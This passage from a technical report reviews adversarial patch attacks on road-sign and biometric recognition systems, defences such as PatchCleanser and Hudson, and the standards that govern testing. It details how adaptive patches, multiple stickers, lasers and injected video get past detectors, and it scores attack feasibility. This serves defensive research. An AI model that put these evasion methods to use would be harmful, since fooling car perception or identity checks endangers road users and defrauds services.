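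A sticker exceeds that limit. On a scale of 0 to 255, a black sticker over a white letter on a stop sign might change a pixel's value from about 230 to about 20. That is a change of 210, compared with limits of 8 and 16 in the pixel-change experiments described earlier. Training against changes within those limits gives little reason to expect resistance to stickers. Gilmer and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits showed how completely a defence can fail outside its ε.

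An attacker who can make tiny changes to chosen pixels usually has access to the images after the camera captures them, like the intruder who erased pedestrians from a roadside camera's video. That intruder has no reason to keep the changes within ε, the size limit assumed in adversarial training. Adversarial training for small changes therefore suits an unusual attacker, who has extensive access but still makes only small changes.

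Developers can train on patches instead. *IPG*, a 2025 paper on generating patches for training, uses equal numbers of patched and clean pictures so that the network doesn't get worse at clean ones. This training is closer to the real threat, but the network still learns only from the kinds of patches the developer included.

### Finding and removing patches

Many defences try to find a patch and erase it, for example by painting it black, before the detector processes the picture. Their inventors tested them on different patches and detectors, so the results were hard to compare. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on 11 patch defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*.

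One benchmark used 13 attack methods and 11 object detectors to make 94 types of patches, then added them to photographs from two public collections to produce 94,000 pictures. The attacker knew the detector's weights. The main tests measured how well the detector could still find people, using average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards correct detections and penalises false ones. Without a defence, the average score was 30.7.

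The table covers the nine defences that have no proof behind them. The lowest score is the worst result across all combinations of attack and detector.

| Defence | What it looks for | Average score | Lowest score | Against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Regions unlike ordinary pictures | 76.5 | 55.8 | More affected than DIFFender |
| PAD | Regions that don't fit the scene | 76.1 | 41.0 | Largely unaffected |
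| NAPGuard | Patches like those in its training data | 75.9 | 46.9 | Affected |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels | 71.6 | 29.6 | Bypassed by smoother patches |
| Adyolo | Patches like those in its training data | 63.1 | 26.6 | Affected |
| SAC | The outline of a patch | 60.9 | 20.6 | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | Unusually disordered pixels | 58.9 | 19.0 | Relatively robust |
| Zmask | Unusually strong responses inside the network | 56.7 | 6.4 | Relatively robust |
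| DIFFender | Regions unlike ordinary pictures | 56.2 | 12.0 | Relatively robust |

Some of these defences have practical problems that their scores don't reflect. PAD takes about 30 seconds per picture, during which a car at 30 miles an hour travels 400 metres. It also tends to mistake people for patches and erase them. Many of the other defences did better than PAD in a test by Zheng and colleagues, who photographed 30 types of printed patches with a phone from up to nine metres away. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight on.

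How accurately a defence located patches was a poor guide to how well it protected the detector. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet restored more correct detections. This may be because a rough mask can cover enough of a patch to disrupt its pattern, while a precise defence that misses a few patches leaves the people they hide undetected.

Patches that resemble ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon, are harder to find. Against one such attack, SAC made no difference to the detectors' score, and DIFFender lowered it by six points. Zheng and colleagues say these patches bypass the defences, but the patches also did much less damage when there was no defence. With NutNet in place, detectors scored 80.5 against this natural-looking attack and 68.0 against T-SEA, an ordinary abstract one, so the abstract patch would still have hidden an attacker better from those detectors.

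Training on more varied patches helped three defences that learn from examples, but by different amounts. After retraining, SAC's score against a type of patch missing from its new training data rose from 4.2 to 71.3, while Adyolo's rose only from 18.3 to 22.4.

Tests on clean photographs may also overstate how well a defence works, because real cameras add noise. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches succeeded against one classifier 58% of the time on clean pictures and over 75% on noisy ones. Noise alone may cause some of that increase, but a car would have to cope with noise and patches together.

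### Why a defence has to face adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Most of Zheng and colleagues' scores don't measure performance against adaptive attacks, because their white-box attacker knew the detector but not the defence placed in front of it.

Let D be a defence that cleans up the picture, and a* the pattern that causes the largest error L(f(a)) on the unprotected network. A test that adds the defence afterwards measures L(f(D(a*))). An attacker who knows about D can instead search for the pattern that does best against both together. Since a* is only one of the available patterns,

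L(f(D(a*))) ≤ max L(f(D(a))), over all permitted a

The standard test therefore never underestimates the defence, but may overestimate it. The overestimate can be large, as it is for LGS, which looks for abrupt changes between pixels. The attacker adds a term to the objective that favours smooth patterns, which LGS does not detect.

Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, and PAD and DIFFender were the defences that held up. The researchers attribute PAD's resistance to its large segmentation model, which makes it hard to calculate which changes would help the attacker, and DIFFender's to its random behaviour. These explanations deserve some suspicion, because *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defeated earlier defences with the same properties by approximating the calculation or averaging over the randomness. PAD and DIFFender may have resisted only the attacks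 tried so far.

The explanation for Jedi and Zmask is more convincing. They look for properties that seem to make a patch work, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch. However, both scored poorly against ordinary attacks.

### Double masking, step by step

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output. The best-known example for patches is PatchCleanser, which works with any image classifier. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) assumes an attacker who knows the classifier and the defence completely and can fill one square anywhere in the image with any pixels. The defender must know the square's maximum size.

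The idea is to hide the patch without knowing where it is. On a picture 224 pixels wide, a square with 2% of the pixels is about 32 pixels wide and has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions. PatchCleanser covers them all with a few larger, overlapping masks. For a picture of width n, a patch of width p and k masks along each side, the distance s from one mask to the next and the width m of each mask are

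s = (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up

m = p + s − 1

With k = 6 mask positions along each axis, the stride s is 33 pixels and the mask width m is 64. Neighbouring masks overlap by 31 pixels, which is enough for at least one of the 6 × 6 = 36 masks to cover a 32-pixel patch completely, wherever it is in the picture. Each mask hides about 8% of the picture.

When a picture arrives, the defence works as follows.

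1. It makes 36 copies, each with a different mask, and classifies them. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it finds the most common label and picks out every copy with a different one.
3. It takes each of those copies in turn and adds every possible second mask. If the label never changes, it returns that label. If the label changes, it discards the copy.
4. If it discards every copy, it returns the most common label from the first step.

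Suppose a sticker makes the classifier label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45". In 35 of the 36 masked copies, enough of the sticker shows to produce that label. In the other, the mask hides the sticker and the classifier outputs "Stop". The defence then adds second masks to this copy. Because the sticker is still hidden, the output stays "Stop", and the defence returns that label.

A better-designed pattern might also cause one of the other copies to be classified as "Yield". But the sticker is still visible in that copy, so one of the second masks will hide it and change the answer to "Stop". The defence then discards "Yield".

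All this assumes that the classifier can recognise the clean sign through any two masks. In symbols, if x is the clean picture, y is its correct label and x ⊙ mᵢ ⊙ mⱼ is the picture with masks i and j added, the condition is

f(x ⊙ mᵢ ⊙ mⱼ) = y for every i and j

If it holds, the defence returns the correct label whatever the patch contains. The copies in step 1 can't all agree on a wrong label, because one of them hides the patch. A wrong label can't pass step 3, because one of the second masks hides the patch. Step 4 can't return a wrong label either, because the copy that hides the patch would already have passed step 3.

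To certify a picture, a tester covers the clean version with every combination of one or two masks from a set of 36 and checks that the classifier labels every result correctly. There are 36 single masks and 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs, which makes 666 masked pictures. The share of test pictures that pass is the certified accuracy, which *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes as a lower bound on accuracy under patch attack.

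### What the best results prove

Xiang and colleagues report 83.9% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures and 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the picture. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats these figures. Without the defence, the same classifier got 84.8% of clean pictures right, so the defence lowers clean accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. It takes about 0.67 seconds per picture. A version with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3%.

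*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% on the same test, the highest reported. The method uses one round of masks, placed so that at least k of them hide each possible patch. If the labels predicted for the masked images disagree and one appears exactly k times, the method returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the most common one.

The published proofs show that the masks cover the patch, but not that this vote gives the right answer. With k = 6, suppose six copies hide the sticker completely and are classified as "Stop". If a seventh copy hides most of the sticker and is also classified as "Stop", the correct label has seven votes instead of six. The rule then returns the most common label, which may be the attacker's. Until someone explains why this can't happen, 62.1% is the safer figure.

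CertMask's claimed speedup is also doubtful. At the settings reported for a 2% patch, its formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masked images, more than the 666 PatchCleanser would need in the worst case.

Traffic signs are harder to certify than the animals and objects in ImageNet. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested PatchCleanser on pictures of German signs, against a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. With two normally trained classifiers, it certified 1.7% and 4.8% of the pictures. When PatchCleanser masks the middle of a speed-limit sign, it hides the digits that distinguish 30, 50 and 80. With one of the two classifiers, it certified none of the 651 speed-limit pictures.

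Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on pictures with the same pairs of masks, favouring masks near the centre, and certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. With the defence, the better classifier also correctly classified 85.7% of pictures carrying real adversarial patches, but the researchers had designed those patches against the undefended classifier. An attacker who adapts to the defence could push accuracy below 85.7%, but not below 60.0% if the patch stays within the limit.

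Certified accuracy is measured on labelled test pictures and doesn't establish whether the picture a car is processing is safe. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains why older masking defences can't certify a picture once a patch has fooled the classifier. One of the masks hides the patch and restores the correct label, which disagrees with the label of the whole picture, so the check fails. MRCert applies different numbers of masks to pictures that appear clean and pictures that appear patched. Its certified accuracy is 35.1% on ImageNet pictures with a patch 16 pixels wide.

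Certified defences also exist for object detectors, but they scored lower than NutNet in Zheng and colleagues' tests. Against a single patch on one detector, the certified defence ObjectSeeker scored 69.2 and NutNet scored 87.4. However, these tests used a fixed attack, and no one has proved a limit on how far an adaptive attacker could lower NutNet's score.

*CertVLA* (2026) extends the masks to robots whose models turn pictures and instructions into movements. It accepts a movement calculated with one mask only if the movement stays consistent whichever second mask is added. A robot could make a certified movement and still fail at its task, for example by dropping a cup.

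### From pixels to a real sign

The 2% limit sounds abstract, but it is easy to convert into centimetres. A square that covers 2% of a picture has sides √0.02 ≈ 0.14 times as long as the picture's. If a sign 75 cm wide fills the picture, the proof covers one square sticker up to

0.14 × 75 cm ≈ 11 cm

wide. Each mask is about 21 cm wide on the same sign. McAfee's two-inch strip of tape would fit within this limit. But it was on a speed-limit sign, the kind Saxena and colleagues found hardest to certify.

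The allowed sticker and the masks both get larger if the sign takes up less of the picture. If the sign fills half the picture's width, the sticker can be up to 21 cm wide and the masks are 43 cm wide. Two masks could hide about two-thirds of a square sign, so the classifier would often fail the test. In a full high-definition frame, a square covering 2% of the picture is about 204 pixels wide and would cover a sign 100 pixels wide. Other software therefore has to find the sign and crop the picture first, and PatchCleanser does not protect that software from a hiding attack.

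The proof doesn't cover a second sticker, even if both are tiny, because it needs at least one copy with no adversarial pixels. If one sticker is at the top of the sign and the other is at the bottom, 60 cm away, no 21 cm mask can hide both, so each of the 36 copies contains at least one of them. Eykholt and colleagues were already using sets of black and white stickers in 2017, and the proof wouldn't cover those either.

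PatchCleanser can handle two patches by masking two places at once, but certifying a picture then requires checking combinations of up to four masks. With 36 masks, that means 66,711 masked pictures, compared with 666 for one patch. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% against two patches that each covered 1% of the image area, and 63.2% against one patch that covered 2%.

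The patch's shape matters too. A strip of tape 2 cm wide and 56 cm long has about the same area as the 11 cm square, but doesn't fit behind any of the masks. The defender can add long, thin masks, but this again makes certification harder.

A sticker on the lens is further outside the limit. Li and colleagues' six blurred dots were spread across the picture, so a mask big enough to hide them all would probably hide the sign as well. A projector that lights the whole sign and a laser that puts a stripe across the picture present the same problem.

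### Consistency across time and sensors

Attacks on the camera often leave a different kind of evidence. A laser stripe may appear in one frame but not the one before, or in one camera but not its neighbour. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that looks for such mismatches. The detector compares pictures from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments, and reports either a normal scene or one of three attacks: blur caused by sound, coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference, or false objects added to the digital picture.

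The attacks were first tested in the CARLA simulator on two driving systems that use both cameras and lidar. Although the attacks affected only the cameras, they lowered the driving score (which combines distance covered with penalties for collisions and violations) by up to 99%. A second sensor is therefore a defence only if the software notices that the sensors disagree and relies on the right one.

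Sahu and colleagues report that their detector outperforms earlier ones, but they assume an attacker who can't query the driving system or read its weights. They accept that stronger adaptive attacks are possible, but suggest these may be impractical in real time. The main version of the detector is also trained on examples of the three attacks, so its success against them doesn't show that it would recognise other attacks.

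*Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) reports that a program running on a compact computer detected laser interference with over 90% accuracy. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the errors are false alarms or missed attacks. If one clean frame in ten set off an alarm, a camera recording 20 frames a second would trigger an average of two false alarms every second. A car could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but it would then respond later to a real attack.

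Consistency checks don't help much against an ordinary sticker. The sticker is physically on the sign, so every camera records it and it is still there in the next frame. Lidar can confirm that there is a sign beside the road, but it is little help in telling whether the number on it is 35 or 85. Production cars' memory of signs is also a form of consistency over time, and it protects a sign only if the car has already detected it correctly.

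An attacker can also design an attack to pass a consistency check. Ju and colleagues' camouflage, for example, creates a false path that is consistent from beginning to end.

### Hudson's trusted frames and trusted links

*Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks*, a 2024 paper by Song, Ozmen and colleagues, presents Hudson, a defence that depends on integrity checks it doesn't include. Hudson gives a language model a written description of what the car has detected over several frames and prompts it to look for inconsistencies before choosing an action. In one example, a stop sign changes into a 100 km/h speed-limit sign as the car approaches. Real signs don't do that, so a cautious driver would slow down.

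Song and colleagues tested five types of attack in CARLA, with 33 set-ups in ten kinds of weather. With GPT-4, Hudson detected 83.3% of attacks (84.48% elsewhere in the paper) and chose a safe action in 86.4%. With two smaller open models, it chose a safe action in 73.9% and 80% of attacks. Four earlier driving systems based on language models crashed or broke traffic rules in about 63% of attacks. One of them detected the sign change but drove on because its instructions did not cover how to respond.

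One important assumption in Hudson's threat model is that the attacker can't interfere before the perception system has started up, so the car has some untampered frames to compare with later ones. This suits attacks that begin partway through the car's approach to a sign, such as a projector switching on. If a sticker is already on the sign when it first comes into view, the car never has a correct reading of that sign. A 100 km/h limit on a city street might still look odd in context, but about half of GPT-4's detections relied on changes over time.

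Hudson also requires cryptographically secure links, so that nobody can alter the list of detections on its way to the language model or the decision on its way back. Otherwise, someone on the car's internal network could send Hudson a consistent but false scene. But a secure link shows only that a message came unchanged from the perception software. If an attacker has replaced that software, the link will deliver its false detections. Hudson therefore also needs secure boot and run-time checks on the software at both ends. Its success rates apply only to a car in which those checks work.

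Hudson's language model receives fixed-format descriptions instead of camera images, so an attacker can change an object's type, speed or position in those descriptions but can't add arbitrary instructions. Song and colleagues chose this design partly because models that process images directly are vulnerable to injected instructions, as Burbano and colleagues later showed with roadside commands.

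### Five attackers

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides machines like these into four layers, which helps show where an attacker is acting. Stickers are outside the machine. A lens attack affects the physical layer, altered data affects the system software and its links, and altered weights affect the decision-making layer, sometimes through updates from the cloud.

In the table, the white-box attacker knows the defence as well as the network. Most entries are inferences from how each defence works, because few researchers have tested a defence against an attacker it wasn't designed for. A car that has to withstand both stickers and altered weights needs at least two of the defences in the table, since no single one covers both.

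| Defence | Black-box, stickers | White-box, stickers | Acts on the lens or sensor | Alters data behind the sensor | Alters the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the model secret | Helps, but some patterns transfer | No, the attacker has the weights | Helps only if the attack depends on the network | No, if the attacker simply erases objects | Helps against attacks that need to know the weights |
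| Adversarial training for small changes | Unreliable, as stickers exceed ε | Unreliable, as stickers exceed ε | Only for changes within ε | Only for changes within ε | No |
| Finding and removing patches | Often, for familiar kinds of patches | Often fails against adaptive attacks | Only with a detector built for that attack | No, if the attacker acts after the defence or erases objects | No |
| Certified patch defence | Yes, on certifiable pictures, for one patch within the limit | The same | No, if the change spreads beyond one mask | Only if the change fits behind one mask and comes before the defence | No, the proof assumes the approved weights |
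| Consistency across time or sensors | Little help, as the sticker stays put | Little help, and the attacker can design for the check | Often, if the disturbance is brief or affects one camera | Helps if the attacker alters only some of the data | Only if a separate, intact system makes the comparison |
| Integrity checks | No | No | No, a hash doesn't cover the glass | Yes, if the camera signs its pictures and the computer checking them is intact | Yes for altered files, but not for a backdoor planted before signing or bits flipped between checks |

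## How do standards and regulators set the attacker's limits?

Researchers can choose an attacker to suit their question, but testing laboratories must all assume the same one for a certificate to mean much. The clearest rules come from biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by features such as faces and fingerprints. Biometric laboratories test separately for attacks in front of the sensor and attacks behind it. The rules for cars are much less clear about how to treat a sticker on a road sign.

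### In front of the camera and behind it

Many banks and government services check a new customer's identity online. The customer photographs an identity document and films their own face with a phone, and software compares the two. An impostor can try to deceive the software through what they show the camera (a presentation attack) or by bypassing the camera and feeding false pictures into the system (an injection attack).

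ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing against presentation attacks, covers artefacts and human features that someone presents to interfere with the system's policy, including silicone masks, faces on screens and adversarial spectacles. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a European technical specification, defines an injection attack as replacing the captured sample before the software extracts features from it. For example, the attacker could install a virtual camera, a program that the phone treats as a real camera, and use it to play a deepfake of the victim.

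In the notation used earlier, a presentation attacker changes the scene from s to s′, so the system outputs f(C(s′)). An injection attacker bypasses the camera C and submits any picture z, so the system outputs f(z).

These are only two of the nine points at which someone could attack a biometric system. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025), a talk by the editor of the European specification, lists the others, including overriding the comparison software, changing its score and altering the stored reference face. Neither test covers them, so a certificate for either one relies on the comparison software being intact but doesn't provide evidence that it is.

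### Counting successful disguises

To test a system against presentation attacks, a laboratory makes several kinds of artefact and presents each kind many times. Choosing the kinds is difficult because there are so many. For fingerprints alone, ISO/IEC estimate that a tester could easily define tens of thousands by varying properties such as material, thickness and moisture. A proper statistical test would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and its error rates still wouldn't apply to a new material.

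The standard also gives an example of how an average can mislead. Two systems are each tested on ten kinds of artefact, with 100 presentations of each kind. The first detects 90% of the attacks overall, catching all of them from nine kinds and none from the tenth. The second detects 85% of the attacks from every kind. An attacker who discovers the tenth kind gets past the first system every time. If something else keeps the tenth kind out, the first system is the better choice.

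NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set requirements for identity services used by US federal agencies. A service that captures and compares faces remotely must accept fewer than 7% of impostor presentations in a test that follows the ISO/IEC method. This limit is much stricter if the laboratory applies it to each kind of artefact separately. If 15 kinds were presented equally often, a system that stopped 14 of them completely and always accepted the fifteenth would pass overall, with 6.7% of presentations accepted, but would fail on the fifteenth kind.

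Even 7% is not a small number if the attacker can keep trying. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

The test result alone doesn't give an attacker's chance of eventually getting in, because real attempts aren't independent and a service can limit how many it allows.

When a service collects biometrics in person, NIST requires an operator to look for unexpected materials on the face or fingers. An attacker's disguise then has to get past a person as well as the software, as in the guarded gate that Gilmer and colleagues described.

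### Why each test needs the other

An attacker who holds a deepfake up to the camera on a screen gives the software two things to detect, the fake face and the screen. According to Carta, the best current systems detect screens easily. If the attacker injects the same video instead, there is no screen to detect, and the picture loses little or no quality. A laboratory that has only tested screens held up to the camera hasn't measured how well the system detects injected video.

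A program that looks for virtual cameras won't detect a silicone mask, because the mask is in front of a real camera.

The two tests overlap to some extent. Any picture C(s′) that a mask can produce is also a picture that someone could inject, so software that rejected every false picture would stop both attacks. NIST expect presentation-attack detection to make injection harder, since the injected video has to look live, but warn that this isn't enough. They therefore set separate requirements for injection:

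- The service must use technical controls that increase confidence in the camera, for example by looking for virtual cameras and for phones whose built-in restrictions someone has removed.
- It must examine the pictures for signs of forgery, and record how often its analysis misses the forgeries used in testing.
- It must send data only over authenticated, protected channels. These stop tampering on the way to the server, but a virtual camera adds the false picture before the data enters the channel.

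The guidelines set a pass mark for detecting presentation attacks but not for detecting injected pictures. They recommend but don't require authenticating the camera or having the device attest to its software. The phone belongs to the applicant, who may be the attacker, so the service can't control it as a manufacturer controls a car's computer.

European rules go further for companies that issue the most trusted electronic signatures and certificates. Biometric Update's *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* reports that those verifying identities remotely have until the end of 2026 to complete tests covering presentation attacks, injection attacks and the accuracy of face matching. For presentation attacks, the rules use ISO/IEC 19989-3 because, according to Carta, the more familiar standard leaves important decisions to each laboratory. ISO/IEC 19989-3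 links the attacks a laboratory tries to the level of assurance the company needs.

Each level of injection testing is in effect a threat model. At a lower level, testers might use a virtual camera or software that imitates an Android phone. At a more advanced level, they take full control of a phone and intercept calls between programs. At the highest level, they can try to alter camera drivers, browsers or the operating system. The attacker can therefore rewrite software on the capturing device, which research on road signs usually rules out.

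An international version, ISO/IEC 25456, was still a working draft, according to ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* page. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned publication date. But Chris Allgrove, chief technology officer of a testing laboratory, expected the standard to take almost two more years to mature, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved* (2026). Laboratories already certify products under the European specification, including several at the high level, according to Biometric Update's *IAD vendors turn to standards testing as biometric injection attacks grow*.

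It is harder to tell how common these attacks are. That article cites a forecast of over 300 million injection attacks in 2028. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* attributes a forecast of over 4 billion by 2028 to the same market report. The two figures don't agree even if the larger one is a total over several years.

### Is a stickered sign a security problem?

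Cars have no equivalent pair of tests. UN Regulations 155 and 156, adopted in 2020, cover cybersecurity and software updates. They have applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024.

Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system, a set of processes for finding risks, reducing them, testing the result and watching for new attacks once the cars are on the road. An authority audits these processes and approves each type of vehicle. Regulation 156 requires similar processes for software updates. The manufacturer must protect updates from tampering (for example, by signing them), record which software each type of vehicle should have, and assess whether an update affects functions that the authority has already approved.

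ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard published in 2021, describes how to analyze the risk of attacks. Engineers list what needs protecting, describe how someone could harm it, rate the harm and feasibility of each attack, and decide how to handle the risk. The standard does not specify how robust a sign detector must be.

A sticker on a sign may not even belong in this analysis, because Regulation 155 defines cybersecurity in terms of cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and the sticker touches no component of the car. But an annex listing threats includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. A patterned sticker does roughly the same thing to a camera, so leaving it out would be hard to justify, although the magnet, unlike the sticker, has to be on the car.

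The alternative is ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system as designed can't handle a situation, such as low sun blinding a camera. Engineers look for these "triggering conditions", estimate the risk, and improve the system or restrict where it operates. But the standard excludes cybersecurity threats.

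Whether someone intends harm determines which standard applies, even when the camera records the same thing. If a fire engine's flashing lights make a detector lose a parked vehicle, as they did in Feldman and colleagues' experiments, the failure is a matter of safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It becomes a security problem if someone puts the same lights by the road to cause a crash. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) treats a maliciously altered sign as a security risk, but also relates adversarial examples to SOTIF.

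The choice affects how engineers judge the risk. In simplified form, a SOTIF analysis estimates

P(condition) × P(harm | condition)

If a pattern that defeats the detector appears by chance on one sign in ten million, the calculated risk is tiny, and engineers may reasonably accept it. But an attacker who knows the pattern can put it on a sign deliberately, which makes the probability at that sign 1. Security analysts therefore estimate how much effort the attack requires instead of how often the pattern occurs by chance.

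A manufacturer can, and probably should, analyse the sticker as both a safety problem and a security problem. Otherwise, the safety team may leave it to the security team because someone made it on purpose, while the security team leaves it to the safety team because nobody broke into a system.

### Scoring three attacks on a stop sign

One method in ISO/SAE 21434, called "attack potential", rates an attack by adding points for what the attacker needs. A higher total means a harder attack. The method comes from the evaluation of secure computer products, and CEN's injection specification uses similar factors.

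Papers that report only successes make it hard to estimate the time and expertise a sticker attack requires. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tried to estimate both by reproducing GRAPHITE, a published method for designing stickers that fool sign classifiers. They had access to the weights of the network they attacked.

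The published code had technical faults, and the paper left out several settings. A new implementation produced stickers that worked under 75.4% of simulated viewing conditions, close to the 77.5% from the original code. Under a different set of simulated conditions, the figure fell to 55.0%. In another test, the stickers' success rate fell from 70% to 23% with a change of perspective, and to between 7% and 18% with several changes at once. In a laboratory test with printed stickers on a real stop sign, a small movement of the camera could determine whether the attack worked.

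Hamon and Junklewitz conclude that an attack on a real road would take significant resources and knowledge. They tested only one method, so their conclusion may not hold for all stickers, but it is a good reason not to rate the attacker as an amateur with little time.

The example below rates three ways to make one car miss a stop sign. The possible scores come from example values in an annex to ISO/SAE 21434. The ratings in the last three columns are illustrative, and a manufacturer's analysts might choose others.

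| Factor | Possible scores | Sticker designed on a public model | Sticker designed on confidential weights | Replaced firmware in one car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
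| Opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | 11 | 18 | 44 |

The annex rates an attack's feasibility as high for totals up to 13, medium for 14 to 19, low for 20 to 24, and very low for 25 or more. The first sticker attack therefore has high feasibility, the second medium, and the firmware attack very low.

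The two stickers differ only in what the attacker has to know. If the design requires restricted information, the total is 14 and the rating drops to medium, and if the weights are strictly confidential, the total is 22 and the rating is low. So an analyst can move the same physical sticker across three ratings by changing one assumption about secrecy.

A leak would have the opposite effect. If someone extracted the weights from one car and published them, the second sticker's score would fall from 18 to 11 for every car with that network, even though the cars themselves hadn't changed. The monitoring that Regulation 155 requires should catch this if the manufacturer counts published weights as a security event.

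The method is awkward for this kind of attack because it rates the effort an attack takes on the assumption that the attack works. A sticker designed on a public model often doesn't work on the car, as Wang and colleagues found when 28 of their 30 combinations failed. A sticker that transfers to the car quickly has a total score of 11, which is high feasibility. But if the attacker needs six months of trials to find one that works, the time score rises from 4 to 17 and the total to 24, which is low feasibility.

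The firmware score is just as sensitive to assumptions about the attacker. Someone who follows a published method might need a month and no confidential information, which lowers the total from 44 to 24. If the attacker is a mechanic who already has the car in the workshop, the opportunity is rated easy and the total falls to 15. This is three points below the score for the sticker designed using confidential weights, although both attacks are rated medium feasibility.

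ISO/SAE 21434 also allows simpler methods, including one that rates an attack's feasibility by how remotely the attacker can carry it out, from high over a network to very low if the attack requires physical access. An analyst who classed the sticker as a physical attack would rate its feasibility very low, regardless of its cost. The categories suit networked computers better than road signs, since this attacker needs physical access to the sign but not to the car.

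Risk depends on impact as well as feasibility. Hamon and Junklewitz compare an attacker who uses stickers with one who breaks into a manufacturer's firmware servers, and judge that an attack on a whole fleet could increase the impact by orders of magnitude. The usual impact scale in ISO/SAE 21434 has four levels, and a single fatal crash already reaches the highest. Unless the manufacturer adds a measure of the attack's scale, an attack on a million cars gets the same impact rating as a sticker at one junction.

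Putting a bag over the sign would score about 1, for the easy opportunity. Hamon and Junklewitz argue that an attack shouldn't count as very likely if an easier one has the same result. The scoring doesn't adjust for this because it rates each attack separately.

### NIST's vocabulary

NIST's adversarial machine learning terminology, by Vassilev and colleagues, gives engineers a common way to describe attackers by listing six capabilities, including control over training labels and the ability to query the model. An attacker who flips bits in loaded weights controls the model. One who plants a backdoor through the training data and triggers it with a sticker controls both the training data and the deployed system's input.

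NIST's category for control of the deployed system's data covers both a sticker and an injected video, although the biometric standards have separate tests for them. An engineer who uses this category in a threat model should therefore also state whether the attacker acts in front of the sensor or behind it.

The terminology also divides attacks by their goal. An "integrity violation" means that the attacker makes the system give wrong outputs, whether or not any file has been altered. A stickered stop sign can therefore cause an integrity violation while the model passes every integrity check. The document is voluntary and sets no minimum attacker that products must withstand.

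### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against several kinds of attack, including poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples, which the Act describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

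The same article requires resilience to errors and inconsistencies in the system's surroundings. One law therefore covers both faded signs and signs altered with stickers, which avoids the gap between the two vehicle standards.

The article covers only some perception systems. Cars fall mainly under existing vehicle-approval laws, which the Commission must bring into line with the Act's requirements when it adopts new vehicle rules. The Act's high-risk category for biometrics excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as the online face check described above. The article can cover software that searches a crowd for faces, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, which might include roadside cameras like those in Hasan and colleagues' experiment.

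These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists directly, such as biometric identification, and the later one applies to AI in products that other safety laws already regulate.

Article 15 doesn't specify what the attacker knows, how large a sticker may be or how often a defence may fail. Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. They were still unfinished when it proposed the delay that November, and their lateness was one of its main reasons.

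A standard test is difficult to write because it needs an attack that different laboratories can repeat. In 2023, Hamon and Junklewitz found no standard software for making physical patches for practical use, and judged that existing tools couldn't yet analyse or counter the threat for an individual model. A standard could still start as the biometric ones did, by listing the kinds of artefact to test and having laboratories report the worst result for each.
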